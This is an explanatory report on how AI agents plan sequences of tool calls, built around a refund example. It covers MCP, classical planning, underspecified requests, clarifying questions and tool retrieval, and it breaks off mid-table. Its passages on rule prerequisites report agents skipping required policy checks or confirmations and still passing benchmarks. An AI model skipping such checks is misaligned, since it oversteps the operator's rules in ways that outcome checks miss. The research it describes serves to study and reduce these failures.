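# How AI agents choose their own sequence of tools from a stated outcome, and how that goes wrong

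## What an agent is given and what it must decide

In this report, an AI agent is a large language model that calls tools in a loop and reads each result before it decides what to do next. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can request, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. Whoever puts an agent to work typically gives it a set of tools and a result to reach, called the stated outcome. The agent must then decide which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs.

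*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that early research mostly tested whether a model could pick one suitable tool and write one valid request to it. Researchers have since turned to long runs in which many calls build on one another, some calls change real records, and an early mistake can affect later calls. Because nobody writes out these sequences in advance, they haven't been checked before they run.

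### Tools, calls and the loop

The only information a model has about a tool is a description of it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models, the main parts of a description are a name, a statement in ordinary prose of what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the parameters, their types, and which ones are required. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a tool named `get_weather` as its example. Its prose is "Get current weather information for a location", and its one required parameter, `location`, is text that should hold a city name or zip code. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide has developers write much the same fields. MCP is widely used. Its main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the July version (Model Context Protocol,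 2026).

A tool call is a request to run a tool, made up of the tool's name and parameters, for instance `get_weather` with `location` set to New York. The model writes the request, and the harness (the software around the model) runs the function and returns the result. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own" and never receives the code behind a tool, only the schema and whatever the function returned.

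The loop then goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the stated outcome and the tool descriptions.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
3. The harness runs them and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation back, and the model either makes further calls or gives a final answer.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without calling a tool. The run can also stop because the model reaches a length limit or refuses to continue, and developers often set a maximum number of rounds. A failed call normally returns a result too. MCP's sample error is a message that the departure date must be in the future. It includes the current date so that the model can correct the departure date and try again.

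Some tools only read information, while others have side effects, which are changes in the world such as a sent message or a deleted record. The loop treats both kinds the same way, even though an agent can repeat a look-up with little harm but may be unable to reverse a payment.

### The same thing in symbols

Xu and colleagues give a formal statement, and a trimmed version of it is enough here. Write *q* for the task and *h*ₜ for the history at step *t*, which is the task followed by every call and result so far. At each step the model reads *h*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ, which is one of two things:

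*a*ₜ = (*d*ₜ, *u*ₜ)  or  *a*ₜ = Finish(*y*)

Here *d*ₜ is a tool, *u*ₜ is a set of parameters for it, and *y* is the final answer. If the model chose a tool, the harness executes the call. The call acts on the current state of the world, *s*ₜ, and it gives back feedback *f*ₜ and a new state:

Exec(*d*ₜ, *u*ₜ; *s*ₜ) → (*f*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

The harness appends *a*ₜ and *f*ₜ to the history, and the next step begins. The trajectory is the ordered record of every call and its feedback, ending with Finish(*y*). Xu and colleagues also define the designer's objective as the reward for completing the task minus some multiple of the cost, which can include the number of calls, the waiting time, the fees or the risk.

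The model chooses each call based on the history *h*ₜ, but the call acts on the state *s*ₜ, which can differ from what the history shows. For example, an order may qualify for a refund even though nothing in the history establishes this, because the agent never checked. The final answer *y* is only the agent's report, and it may not match what the agent did, which is shown by the final state (the records and files as they stand at the end).

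### A refund for a broken parcel

Suppose an online shop wants its customer service agent to achieve one outcome, a refund for the customer whose parcel arrived broken. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | What it needs | What it returns | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` | a name or e-mail address | the customer number | none |
| `get_order` | the customer number | the order, with its number and contents | none |
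| `check_policy` | the order | whether the shop's rules allow a refund | none |
| `issue_refund` | the order | a refund reference | money leaves the shop's account |
| `send_message` | the refund reference and a text | confirmation | the customer receives a message |

The shop has also told the agent, in its written instructions, to check the refund policy before paying anyone.

A good run takes five calls. The agent looks up the e-mail address on the complaint and gets customer 4471. It looks up that customer's order and gets number 9023, a lamp delivered on Tuesday. It calls `check_policy` on the order and learns that the rules cover goods damaged in transit. It then calls `issue_refund` on the order, gets the reference RF-118, and includes that reference in its call to `send_message`. Finally, it reports that it has refunded the customer. The stated outcome doesn't name any of these tools,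 so the model works out the sequence from their descriptions, the instructions and the results of earlier calls.

### Steps that the tools force and steps that only a rule requires

`get_order` has to follow `find_customer` because it needs a customer number, and in this shop only `find_customer` returns one. A call has a data dependency when it needs a value that only an earlier call returns, and this fixes the sequence of the two calls. `send_message` depends on `issue_refund` in the same way.

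MCP now relies on such dependencies by design. The July 2026 version of the protocol has no sessions, so a server cannot use the connection to link one call to the next. The specification gives the example of a shopping cart, in which a tool called `create_basket` returns a `basket_id` that the model must include in every later `add_item` call.

Tool calls can also have to run in a certain order because one changes a state that another depends on, even if no value passes between them. *Work Agents* (2026) cites an example from the ToolSandbox benchmark in which a phone's cellular service must be on before the agent can send a message. If the agent forgets to turn the service on, it finds out because the message fails to send.

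`check_policy` is different because `issue_refund` uses nothing it returns. The refund call needs the order, which the agent has had since its second call. If the agent skips the check, the refund tool still pays out and returns a valid reference, and the agent still sends the message. The check is a rule prerequisite, meaning a step that a rule requires before another, even though the later call would run without it.

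Five calls can be made in 120 different orders. If every call that lacks its input fails, only three of those orders run from start to finish. All three begin with `find_customer` and `get_order`, and they differ only in whether `check_policy` comes before the refund, between the refund and the message, or last. Only the first of these follows the shop's rule. Failed calls therefore reveal the problem in 117 of the 120 orders, but not in the two that break the rule and still finish. They also don't reveal it when the agent makes the other four calls and skips the policy check.

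*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around almost this case, in which an agent must refund a duplicate charge and then notify the customer. The notification has a data dependency on the refund because it needs the identifier that the refund returns. The refund, however, can go through with the right tool, charge and amount before the agent has established that the charge is a duplicate. The benchmark requires evidence about the same charge, not just any earlier check, so reading the amount of one charge does not support refunding another, even if the amounts match. By that standard, an agent would not meet the prerequisite if it ran `check_policy` on the customer's previous order and then refunded order 9023, or if it checked the right order, learned that the rules forbid a refund and issued one anyway.

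Breaking a rule prerequisite is only one kind of misconduct by an agent. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, has a matching category limited to operations that the user has authorised and the system can carry out, but where the agent skips a check, omits a confirmation or does things in the wrong order. An agent commits a different kind of fault if it issues a refund nobody asked for, or if it carries on after the payment tool has timed out and left it unclear whether the money moved.

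Whether a tool exposes a skipped step depends on its design. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls a tool "policy-permissive" if it executes any well-formed call, even when the rules forbid the change. For example, an airline's cancellation tool might confirm that the reservation exists and then cancel it, whatever the fare conditions. The paper contrasts this with a self-enforcing tool, such as a retail one that first checks whether the order is still pending and returns an error if it is not. The shop could rebuild `issue_refund` to make a similar check. It could also make the tool require an approval code that only `check_policy` issues, which would turn the rule prerequisite into a data dependency. In the refund example it has done neither, so the rule exists only as a sentence that the model is supposed to follow.

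Agents often skip such steps. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports on "near misses", changes that an agent made without a look-up that the policy required, in tasks that the benchmark still marked as passed. For a plain agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls, near misses made up 47.6% of the successful changes in passed retail tasks and 25.4% in airline tasks. These agents reached the right final state, so checking only that state would not have revealed the missing look-ups.

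*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped the relations among 50,011 real tool interfaces. Three language models voted on each pair of tools, and a fourth broke ties. They labelled 43,087 links "hard", meaning strong dependence, and 104,416 "soft", meaning a looser, conditional relation. By that count, the tools force about 29% of the links. Most soft links probably reflect a sensible habit rather than a rule, and the labels are language models' judgements. Still, an agent would get no error if it ignored most of the order that a competent person would see among these tools.

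### Who chooses the sequence

A developer can make sure that the check comes before the refund by writing a program that makes the calls in that order. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents in the way that most developers now do. In a workflow, models and tools run along "predefined code paths", while in an agent, the model directs the process and its own use of tools.

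A workflow would handle the refund with a short program that finds the customer, fetches the order, checks the policy, and then either pays and sends the message or hands the case to a person. A model might still read the complaint and write the message. But the program can call `issue_refund` only after `check_policy`, so a model that misreads the instructions cannot issue the refund before the policy check.

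In model-driven composition, the model rather than the programmer chooses the tools, their order and their parameters while the task runs. AWS's *Strands Agents and the Model-Driven Approach* uses "model-driven" in this sense for Strands, the company's toolkit for building agents. This approach lets an agent handle cases the programmer did not foresee, such as a customer with two accounts, or a parcel that held three orders, one of which broke. The drawback is that applying the shop's rule now depends on the model.

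### Planners and web services before language models

Machines were finding the steps to a stated goal long before language models. Classical planning, a branch of AI, has worked on this problem since at least 1971, when Fikes and Nilsson published the planning system STRIPS. A person describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can be performed, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to the goal. Since 1998, the usual notation has been the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which puts the available actions in one file and the particular problem in another.

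In that notation the refund action might look like this:

- Action: `issue_refund`
- Preconditions: the order is known; the policy check has come out in favour
- Effects: the customer has the money; a refund reference exists

A planner treats the two preconditions the same way, although one is a practical necessity and the other is a rule. It will not schedule the payment before the order is known or before the policy check is done. A finished plan can also be formally verified. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify what agents do, mentions VAL, a program that checks whether a plan leads from the starting state to the goal.

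This guarantee holds only for the world as someone described it. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) lists the assumptions of classical planning: nothing changes except through the planner's own actions, every action has a predictable outcome, and the planner has complete information about the world. Payment services and customers don't meet these assumptions. Somebody also has to write the preconditions and effects of every action by hand, which is slow and easy to get wrong. If that person forgets the policy check, the planner will produce a valid plan that breaks the rule.

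In the early 2000s, researchers in a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried to bring the same idea to the web. Their language, OWL-S, let the provider of a web service publish a machine-readable description of what the service did, how a program could call it, and its inputs, outputs, preconditions and results. A software agent given only a high-level objective would then discover suitable services, combine them and run them. People now ask nearly the same of a language model with a set of tools, except that every part of an OWL-S description had to be formal.

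Language models removed that labour. A developer writes a sentence or two about what `issue_refund` does and lists its parameters, and a model can usually fit the tool into a plan. But an MCP tool definition has no field for formally stating what must be true before a call or what will be true after it. The definition can carry optional annotations about the tool's behaviour, but client programs must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Any other hint about preconditions has to go into the prose, and the model may not act on it. *TESS* (2026), a paper on planning for agents that act in physical surroundings, says that the decisions of language models are often opaque and come with no guarantee of correctness.

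One could try to have both by letting a language model translate an ordinary request into PDDL and leaving the search to a planner, but the translation is then the weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that on the Planetarium benchmark, models nearly always wrote well-formed PDDL, but it captured the intended problem in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. Planetarium dates from 2024, and current models may well do better. When a translation is wrong, though, the planner would still return a plan that is provably correct for the wrong problem.

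## Stating the outcome so that a sequence can be worked out

The shop's stated outcome, a refund for the customer whose parcel arrived broken, was enough because the case was simple. The customer had one account and one recent order, and the rules allowed the refund. In a messier case, an agent can't tell a right sequence of calls from a wrong one until somebody has settled five things:

- The end state. The customer has the money back for the broken order and a message with the refund reference.
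- What must not change. The customer's other orders and account details stay as they are.
- The limits. The agent may refund orders of up to £100, and it may write to nobody but the customer.
- Who may authorise an exception. If the rules forbid the refund, the duty manager can still allow it. The customer can't.
- When to stop. The run ends when the message has gone out, or when the agent has reported the case to the manager. Without the second condition, an agent that isn't allowed to pay has no proper way to finish.

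The shop doesn't have to put all five in one message, because limits and exceptions are the same for every complaint and can go in the agent's standing instructions. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't determine a single intended sequence of actions. Because the definition includes context, the same sentence can be clear in one shop and unclear in another. The definition is a little strict, since two sequences that reach the same end state and break no rule are equally good.

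### The refund request written three ways

| Version | Request | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Please sort out the broken parcel complaint. | Almost everything after `find_customer` and `get_order`. The agent might refund the order, only send an apology, or stop and report what it found. |
| Adequate | Refund the order that arrived broken if our policy allows it and it cost £100 or less. Change nothing else. Otherwise stop and report to the duty manager, who alone can make exceptions. You're done when the customer has the refund reference or the manager has your report. | Which order to refund, and whether to call `issue_refund` at all. Both depend on what earlier calls return. |
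| Over-specified | Find the customer by e-mail, get their latest order, check the policy, issue the refund and send them the reference. | Nothing. The request fixes all five calls and their order. |

The over-specified version works only if the lamp is the customer's latest order. If the customer also bought a kettle on Wednesday, every call still succeeds, but the shop refunds the kettle instead. The request also includes a policy check but no instruction for what to do if the policy rules out a refund, so an agent that follows it literally pays anyway.

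According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Claude follows instructions that are too specific even when it would do better to change course. When instructions are too vague, it falls back on industry best practice, which may not suit the task.

### Looking it up, inferring it or asking

Even the adequate version can leave something unspecified. Say the customer received two fragile orders this week, each worth £60, and wrote only that "my parcel" arrived broken. The agent can try to look up which order the customer means, infer it or ask.

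The agent should first look it up whenever a tool can settle the question, because a read-only call uses few resources and interrupts nobody. But this only works for recorded facts. If the shop has no record of which parcel broke, the agent has to guess or ask.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *A* the cost of asking, including the delay and the customer's patience. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

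*p* × *L* > *A*

Suppose the agent is 90% sure from the complaint that the lamp broke, a mistaken refund loses £60, and asking costs £2. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.1 × £60 = £6, more than the £2 for asking, so the agent should ask. With these amounts, it should guess only if it is at least about 97% sure.

If the shop can cancel a mistaken refund for £3, the expected cost of guessing drops to 30p, and the agent should go ahead. But this assumes that somebody always notices the mistake in time. If they notice only half the time, the average loss is £31.50, guessing costs £3.15, and asking is better again. An agent that guesses should therefore tell the user what it assumed, so that they can catch an error while it is still cheap to fix. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to the company's newest models, recommends prompting the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state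 them. The model should stop to ask only if it is blocked, the scope changes significantly, the user has to make a decision, or the next action is destructive or can't be undone.

When a step needs someone's permission, the agent has to ask for it, however likely approval is. If only the duty manager may waive the policy, the agent can't waive it just because the manager would almost certainly agree.

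Inferring a missing value is difficult because the best value for one step may depend on steps the agent hasn't reached yet. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, a 2026 ICAPS workshop paper, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues study plans whose parameters are only partly specified. In their travel demonstration, a classical planner orders the main steps, such as booking a flight and a hotel, and a language-model agent chooses each booking. The planner's description may leave out the carrier, departure time and budget, which the agent infers from the context, what it knows about the traveller, and the later steps in the plan.

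This freedom leads to errors even when a booking succeeds. The agent may book something other than what the plan named, for example because the planned hotel was over budget, or it may make two bookings whose times clash. A monitoring module checks for both problems after every booking. If the item differs from the plan, the system keeps the booking, updates the planner's description and replans the remaining steps. If the times clash, it removes the latest booking and replans. It cannot yet handle cases where nothing available fits the budget, since that could mean undoing earlier bookings. Daneshi and colleagues report no success rates, so the demonstration shows only that the approach can work. The monitor compares bookings with the plan rather than with what the traveller wanted, so every later step could treat a wrong guess about the traveller's wishes as fact.

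### What happens when part of the request is missing

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *AM-Bench* which gaps in a task description do the most damage. They wrote 48 tasks in full, then made six worse versions of each by leaving the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context includes the inputs and sources the agent needs. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted all seven versions of each task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers scored every run against the full task, including restrictions the agent had not seen.

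Nobody answered the agents' questions during these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the full request.

| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
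| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal or the context was missing, most runs didn't finish, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with the full request, but every finished run broke a constraint. This result is partly due to the design, because an agent can't knowingly obey a restriction it hasn't been told about, and the tasks deliberately offered tools that the full request prohibited. Still, the calls go through when a constraint is missing, just as they do when the policy check is skipped in the refund example.

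Agents also rarely ask about constraints. If their questions were spread evenly over the tasks, the estimated gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in only about 4% of those runs. This may be because an agent can keep spending without a spending limit, whereas a missing goal forces it to stop and think about what to do. Whoever writes the request therefore can't count on the agent to ask about a limit they forgot.

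### How often agents ask, and what they gain

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from existing tasks to make 285 underspecified versions, and gave agents a tool called `ask_user`. A second language model answered as the user and could reveal only the deleted information. The results below are for two of the three task sets, and a task counts as a success if at least one of three runs succeeds.

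| Model | Tool-use tasks: runs with a question | Success without and with `ask_user` | Code repair: runs with a question | Success without and with `ask_user` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Asking questions improved performance on the tool-use tasks but didn't fully restore it. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had solved all the original tasks, and asking raised its score on the altered versions from 47% to 78%. The size of the initial drop partly reflects how the tasks were selected. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that leading models could do and made sure that agents had consistently failed on half the altered versions. On a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of runs but gained only 6.5 points.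 Those tasks were hard even with full instructions.

These models date from late 2025. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask questions where earlier models would have made assumptions. But how often an agent asks depends on its harness as well as its model. In AM-Bench, which used models from 2026, agents in one harness asked questions in an average of 26.6% of underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

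A sentence or two in the prompt can also change how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. With the busy executive, it still gained 16.7 points in partial progress, about two thirds of the 25.6 points it gained with the waiting user. Many of the extra questions seem to have helped little.

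### Whether they ask the right thing

A language model acting as judge found fault with many of the questions agents asked in LHAW, most often for packing several questions into one. Of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked any questions, the judge flagged 97% for question quality and 38% for asking too much. Across all the models, it flagged 26% of runs with questions for asking too little, and 48% of those that failed.

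*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that performance often levels off or falls as agents ask more questions, because the answers bring irrelevant or unusable material into the conversation. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) accounts for this by deducting four of ten points if a model's questions miss the most important unknown. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes what a phone agent could infer from the user's history, such as a usual restaurant, from what it can only learn by asking, such as tonight's party size. It scores agents on whether they get all of the second kind without asking the user about the first. Agents had particular trouble with the information they had to ask for.

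Agents may find vague wording harder to spot than a plain omission. Pu and colleagues observed that phrases like "the file" often lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a complete deletion may let them notice the gap. Huang and colleagues' results for goals fit this. With nobody answering, agents did better with an ambiguous goal than with a missing one (25.0% against 12.5%). In the estimates with answers, they did worse with the ambiguous goal (31.6% against 36.6%).

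Prompting alone may not fix the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They instead trained a model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer and the other on whether the request was ambiguous. Another trained system, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Combining questions with real tool use is harder. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) has 516 tasks in which the agent must clarify something, report that the task is impossible or get approval, and the best system succeeded on 48.6% of them.

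### What real requests leave out

In all these experiments, researchers removed information on purpose. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, looked first at what people leave out on their own. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and compared the first version of each question with the final one. The final version added something in 176 of 203 pairs. In those 176 pairs, the first version lacked the scope, such as a period or place, 45% of the time, a precise technical term 37% of the time, and a preference about the answer 33% of the time. Three people are a small sample, but the list is useful for checking a request.

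Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave the edited questions to three research agents. The answers met the original need less well, but their citations supported the claims about as reliably as before, so a reader who checked only the citations would have missed the problem. The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and even when they did, they often carried on without asking.

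*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on a much larger record of 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Users' requests in such sessions often depend on things they never spell out, like the state of a folder or an earlier remark. To turn a session into a test, Lv and colleagues rebuilt the files as they were at the start, rewrote the request so that it made sense by itself, and wrote a program to check the final state. They kept only sessions whose intent they could recover and dropped tasks that needed subjective judgement, which left 281 tasks. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of them in an average run.

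The rewriting makes the tasks fair to score, but it also removes some of the vagueness that made the requests realistic. If a user wrote "fix it like last time", the benchmark's version would have to specify what to fix and how. The score therefore measures how well an agent carries out real work more than how well it interprets real requests. Of the finished tasks, 91.8% include a constraint such as a file path, a format or a prohibition, but the employees' original requests may have included one less often.

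### Describing outcomes instead of steps

Model developers now advise people to describe the result and let the model choose the steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing "the destination rather than every step". Its sample prompt for customer service asks the model to resolve the issue end to end. The prompt defines success partly as deciding eligibility from the policy and account data, and tells the model to ask for "the smallest missing field" if evidence is missing. The guide's template lists the goal, success criteria, constraints and stop rules separately. OpenAI makes an exception for cases where the exact path matters, which would cover the shop's rule that the policy check comes before the refund.

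The template has no separate place for who may approve what, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* suggests a short policy under which the agent may read files and make local changes within the task, but needs confirmation for purchases, destructive acts, changes to outside systems, or a material expansion of the task. The GPT-6 guide adds that the agent should finish all the work it is already allowed to do before it asks for approval. In the shop, the agent would find the order and check the shop's policy before asking the manager to approve one specific refund. Anthropic's field guide suggests settling gaps before the work begins by having Claude interview the user one question at a time, prioritizing questions whose answers would change the design.

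The published evidence for this advice is indirect. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut token use by 41% to 66%. OpenAI calls these figures "directional". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Both results compare short prompts with long ones, rather than a stated outcome with a list of steps that carries the same information.

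Much of what the companies cut was repetition, examples and style rules, such as when to write comments in code. A shop that trims its instructions in the same way might delete the sentence about checking the policy, so it should test whether the agent follows the rules as well as whether it finishes the task.

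## Offering the tools and choosing among them

With five tools, the shop's harness can send the model all five descriptions and let it choose. The model picks a tool by writing the tool's name, much as it writes any other text, with no separate mechanism for choosing. Its choice therefore depends on the request, the history and the wording of the descriptions in its context (the text it can read at that moment).

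Suppose the shop then connects the agent to its warehouse, accounting and marketing systems, and the five tools become 400. The developer can offer them in three ways:

- List everything. The harness sends the model every description in every round.
- Retrieve first. A search program picks the tools that look relevant to the request, and the harness sends only those.
- Let the model search. The model starts with a search tool and uses it to look up other tools during the run.

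### What a long list costs

Tool descriptions take up a lot of room. The descriptions of 58 tools from GitHub, Slack and three other common services come to about 55,000 tokens (words or parts of words), according to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*.

A long list of tools can also make the model choose worse, though measurements differ on when this starts. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* puts the threshold for Claude at 30 to 50 tools. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 did about as well with 128 tools as with 10. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which performance fell by 7% to 85% with 49 to 741 tools. For longer lists, *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) and *HumanMCP* (2026) measured how often the model picked the right tool, and *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured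 how often it finished the task.

| Source | Model | Shorter list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* | Qwen3.6-plus | 92.4% with 15 tools | 78.2% with 640 tools |
| *HumanMCP* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.4% with 500 tools | 65% with 2,000 tools |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 75.3% with no added tools | 65.3% with 1,500 added tools |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 87.2% with no added tools | 83.3% with 1,500 added tools |

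The stronger model lost less, and newer models may lose even less. But Zheng and colleagues deliberately added only tools unrelated to the task. A shop with 400 tools probably has several that concern refunds, and those are harder to tell apart.

### How retrieval picks tools, and why it misses some

The usual form of retrieval works like this:

1. In advance, an embedding model turns each tool description into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
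2. When a request arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too.
3. The search program scores every tool by how closely the two vectors point the same way.
4. It sorts the tools by score, and the harness loads the top few, say five.

If **q** is the vector of the request and **d** the vector of a description, a common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

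Each score depends only on the request and one tool's description. For the request "a refund for the customer whose parcel arrived broken", the top five tools might be `issue_refund`, `get_refund_status`, `track_parcel`, `get_order` and `send_message`. `find_customer` might come twentieth, and `check_policy` far lower, because its description is about the shop's rules, which the request doesn't mention.

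If the harness leaves out `find_customer`, the run stalls and somebody notices, but if it leaves out `check_policy`, the refund still goes through. The trajectory then looks the same as if the agent had ignored the rule, although the harness never offered it the tool. The more careful request in the previous section, which included "if our policy allows it", would have raised the score of `check_policy`.

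Even a good search can easily miss one of several tools. If it finds each of the five refund tools with 90% probability, independently of the others, it finds all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often a search returns every tool a request needs. The main test used 345 requests in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, with 456 tools to search and 2 to 12 needed per request. Plain embedding search put the complete set in its top 16 results for only 2.0% of requests with one embedding model and 6.4% with another, and it usually missed even the tool that carries out the request itself. Having a language model split the request into parts first raised the share of needed tools found from 19.0% to 41.7%, but the search still found the complete set for only 3.5% of requests.

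Two methods that needed labelled data or more computation did better. A retriever trained on 90 labelled requests for the same tools found the complete set 32.8% of the time. A language model that browsed the catalogue app by app did so 30.1% of the time, but took about five minutes and a median of 31 model calls per request. In 162 of its 241 failures, the main cause was that it stopped after finding the tool that does what was requested, without finding the tools that supply that tool's inputs.

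Zhang then gave an agent the trained retriever's top 16 tools on 60 tasks. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks where those 16 included every tool it needed, and on 2 of the 39 where they didn't. Those 39 tasks may have been harder, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the failures, because the agent succeeded on 26 of them when given exactly the right tools.

A natural fix is for the search to follow data dependencies, so that when it finds `get_order`, it also loads whichever tool returns the customer number that `get_order` needs. This would recover `find_customer` but not `check_policy`, which is required by a rule, not by another tool's inputs. The fix also depends on descriptions that specify what each tool returns, and none of the 257 tools from real MCP servers in Zhang's second test declared an output format. *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) proposes scoring whole sets of tools rather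 than one tool at a time. A system trained that way could learn that policy checks belong with refunds, if the shop's training examples include the check.

### Letting the model search during the run

OpenAI's *Tool search* describes the third option. The developer sorts tools into groups and marks the tools to load only when needed. At first, the model's context contains only the name and description of each group. When the model needs a tool, it runs a search, which adds the full definitions of the matching tools to the end of its context. The search leaves two entries in the trajectory, `tool_search_call` and `tool_search_output`, and the second lists the tools that became available.

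An agent that can search for tools again can recover from some of the misses above. When it reads that `get_order` requires a customer number, it can search for a tool that finds customers. But no result prompts it to look for a policy check, so it has to remember the rule.

Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, found that the agent's own searches were the weak point. They work for Arcade, which sells a tool recommendation system, and tested it with the coding agent Codex on multi-step office tasks. The first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions. In the other 23, it missed 24 required calls. No search ever returned 13 of these, and 10 came back only when the agent later searched for a part of the task that it had left out of its first search. The researchers blame the ranking for only one of the 24.

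Anthropic reports that in its own tests, on-demand search cut token use by 85% and raised accuracy on large tool libraries from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. VentureBeat reported that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4, on-demand search cut token use by 47% at the same accuracy, on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected. The companies used different tests, so these figures don't show whose search is better.

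In an outside comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested seven gateways, programs that stand between an agent and many MCP servers. Four list every tool and three make the model search. With GPT-5.4 and 1,500 irrelevant tools, the searching gateways scored 85.6%, against 83.3% for the listing ones. This difference of three or four tasks out of 150, in a single run, is too small to show reliably which approach is better. Context use differed far more. As the number of added tools rose from none to 1,500, the listing gateways' use rose from 8,300 to 233,300 tokens per turn, and the searching gateways' from 9,100 to 12,600. Listing was faster with no added tools (20.8 seconds per task against 30.1) but slower with 1,500 (64.1 against 38.7).

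Searching for tools is also harder for the model. GPT-5.1 finished 75.3% of tasks when it had the full list and no added tools, but 47.5% when it had to search. With one gateway that required a strict series of look-ups, it finished only 23.3%, because it skipped look-ups and called tools that didn't exist.

Partee and colleagues estimate that with fewer than about 25 to 28 tools, giving the agent a fixed list is cheaper than having it search. Each search adds a round in which the harness resends the conversation. Compared with sessions given a list of 100 tools, Codex sessions with one search used a median of 28.2% less input, but those with three used 32.3% more. Searching also saves a smaller share of money than of tokens, because providers charge only about a tenth of the normal price for text they have recently processed. In Arcade's tests, input fell by 17% with Codex and 40% with Claude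 Code, but the bills fell by 5.5% and 21.8%.

These options can also be combined. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded and leaving the rest to search. The shop should also keep `check_policy` loaded, even if the agent rarely uses it, because its absence causes no error. Loading it once through search may not be enough, because according to Anthropic's *Tool search*, tools found that way can drop out when the software shortens a long conversation, and the agent then has to search again.

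### Many small tools or a few large ones

A developer can also shorten the list by merging tools. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested how far to merge them. It used 81 tasks in nine areas, including smart homes, warehouses and healthcare, and divided the same functions into tools in four ways. The finest division had 8 to 10 tools with one operation each. The next had four tools, for checking status, acting, configuring and analysing. The third had one tool for reading and one for writing, and the last had a single tool for everything. Nine small models running on one workstation attempted each task three times with each version, for a total of 8,748 runs. The tools were simulations with fixed responses.

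| Tools offered | Finished the task | Correct parameters | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
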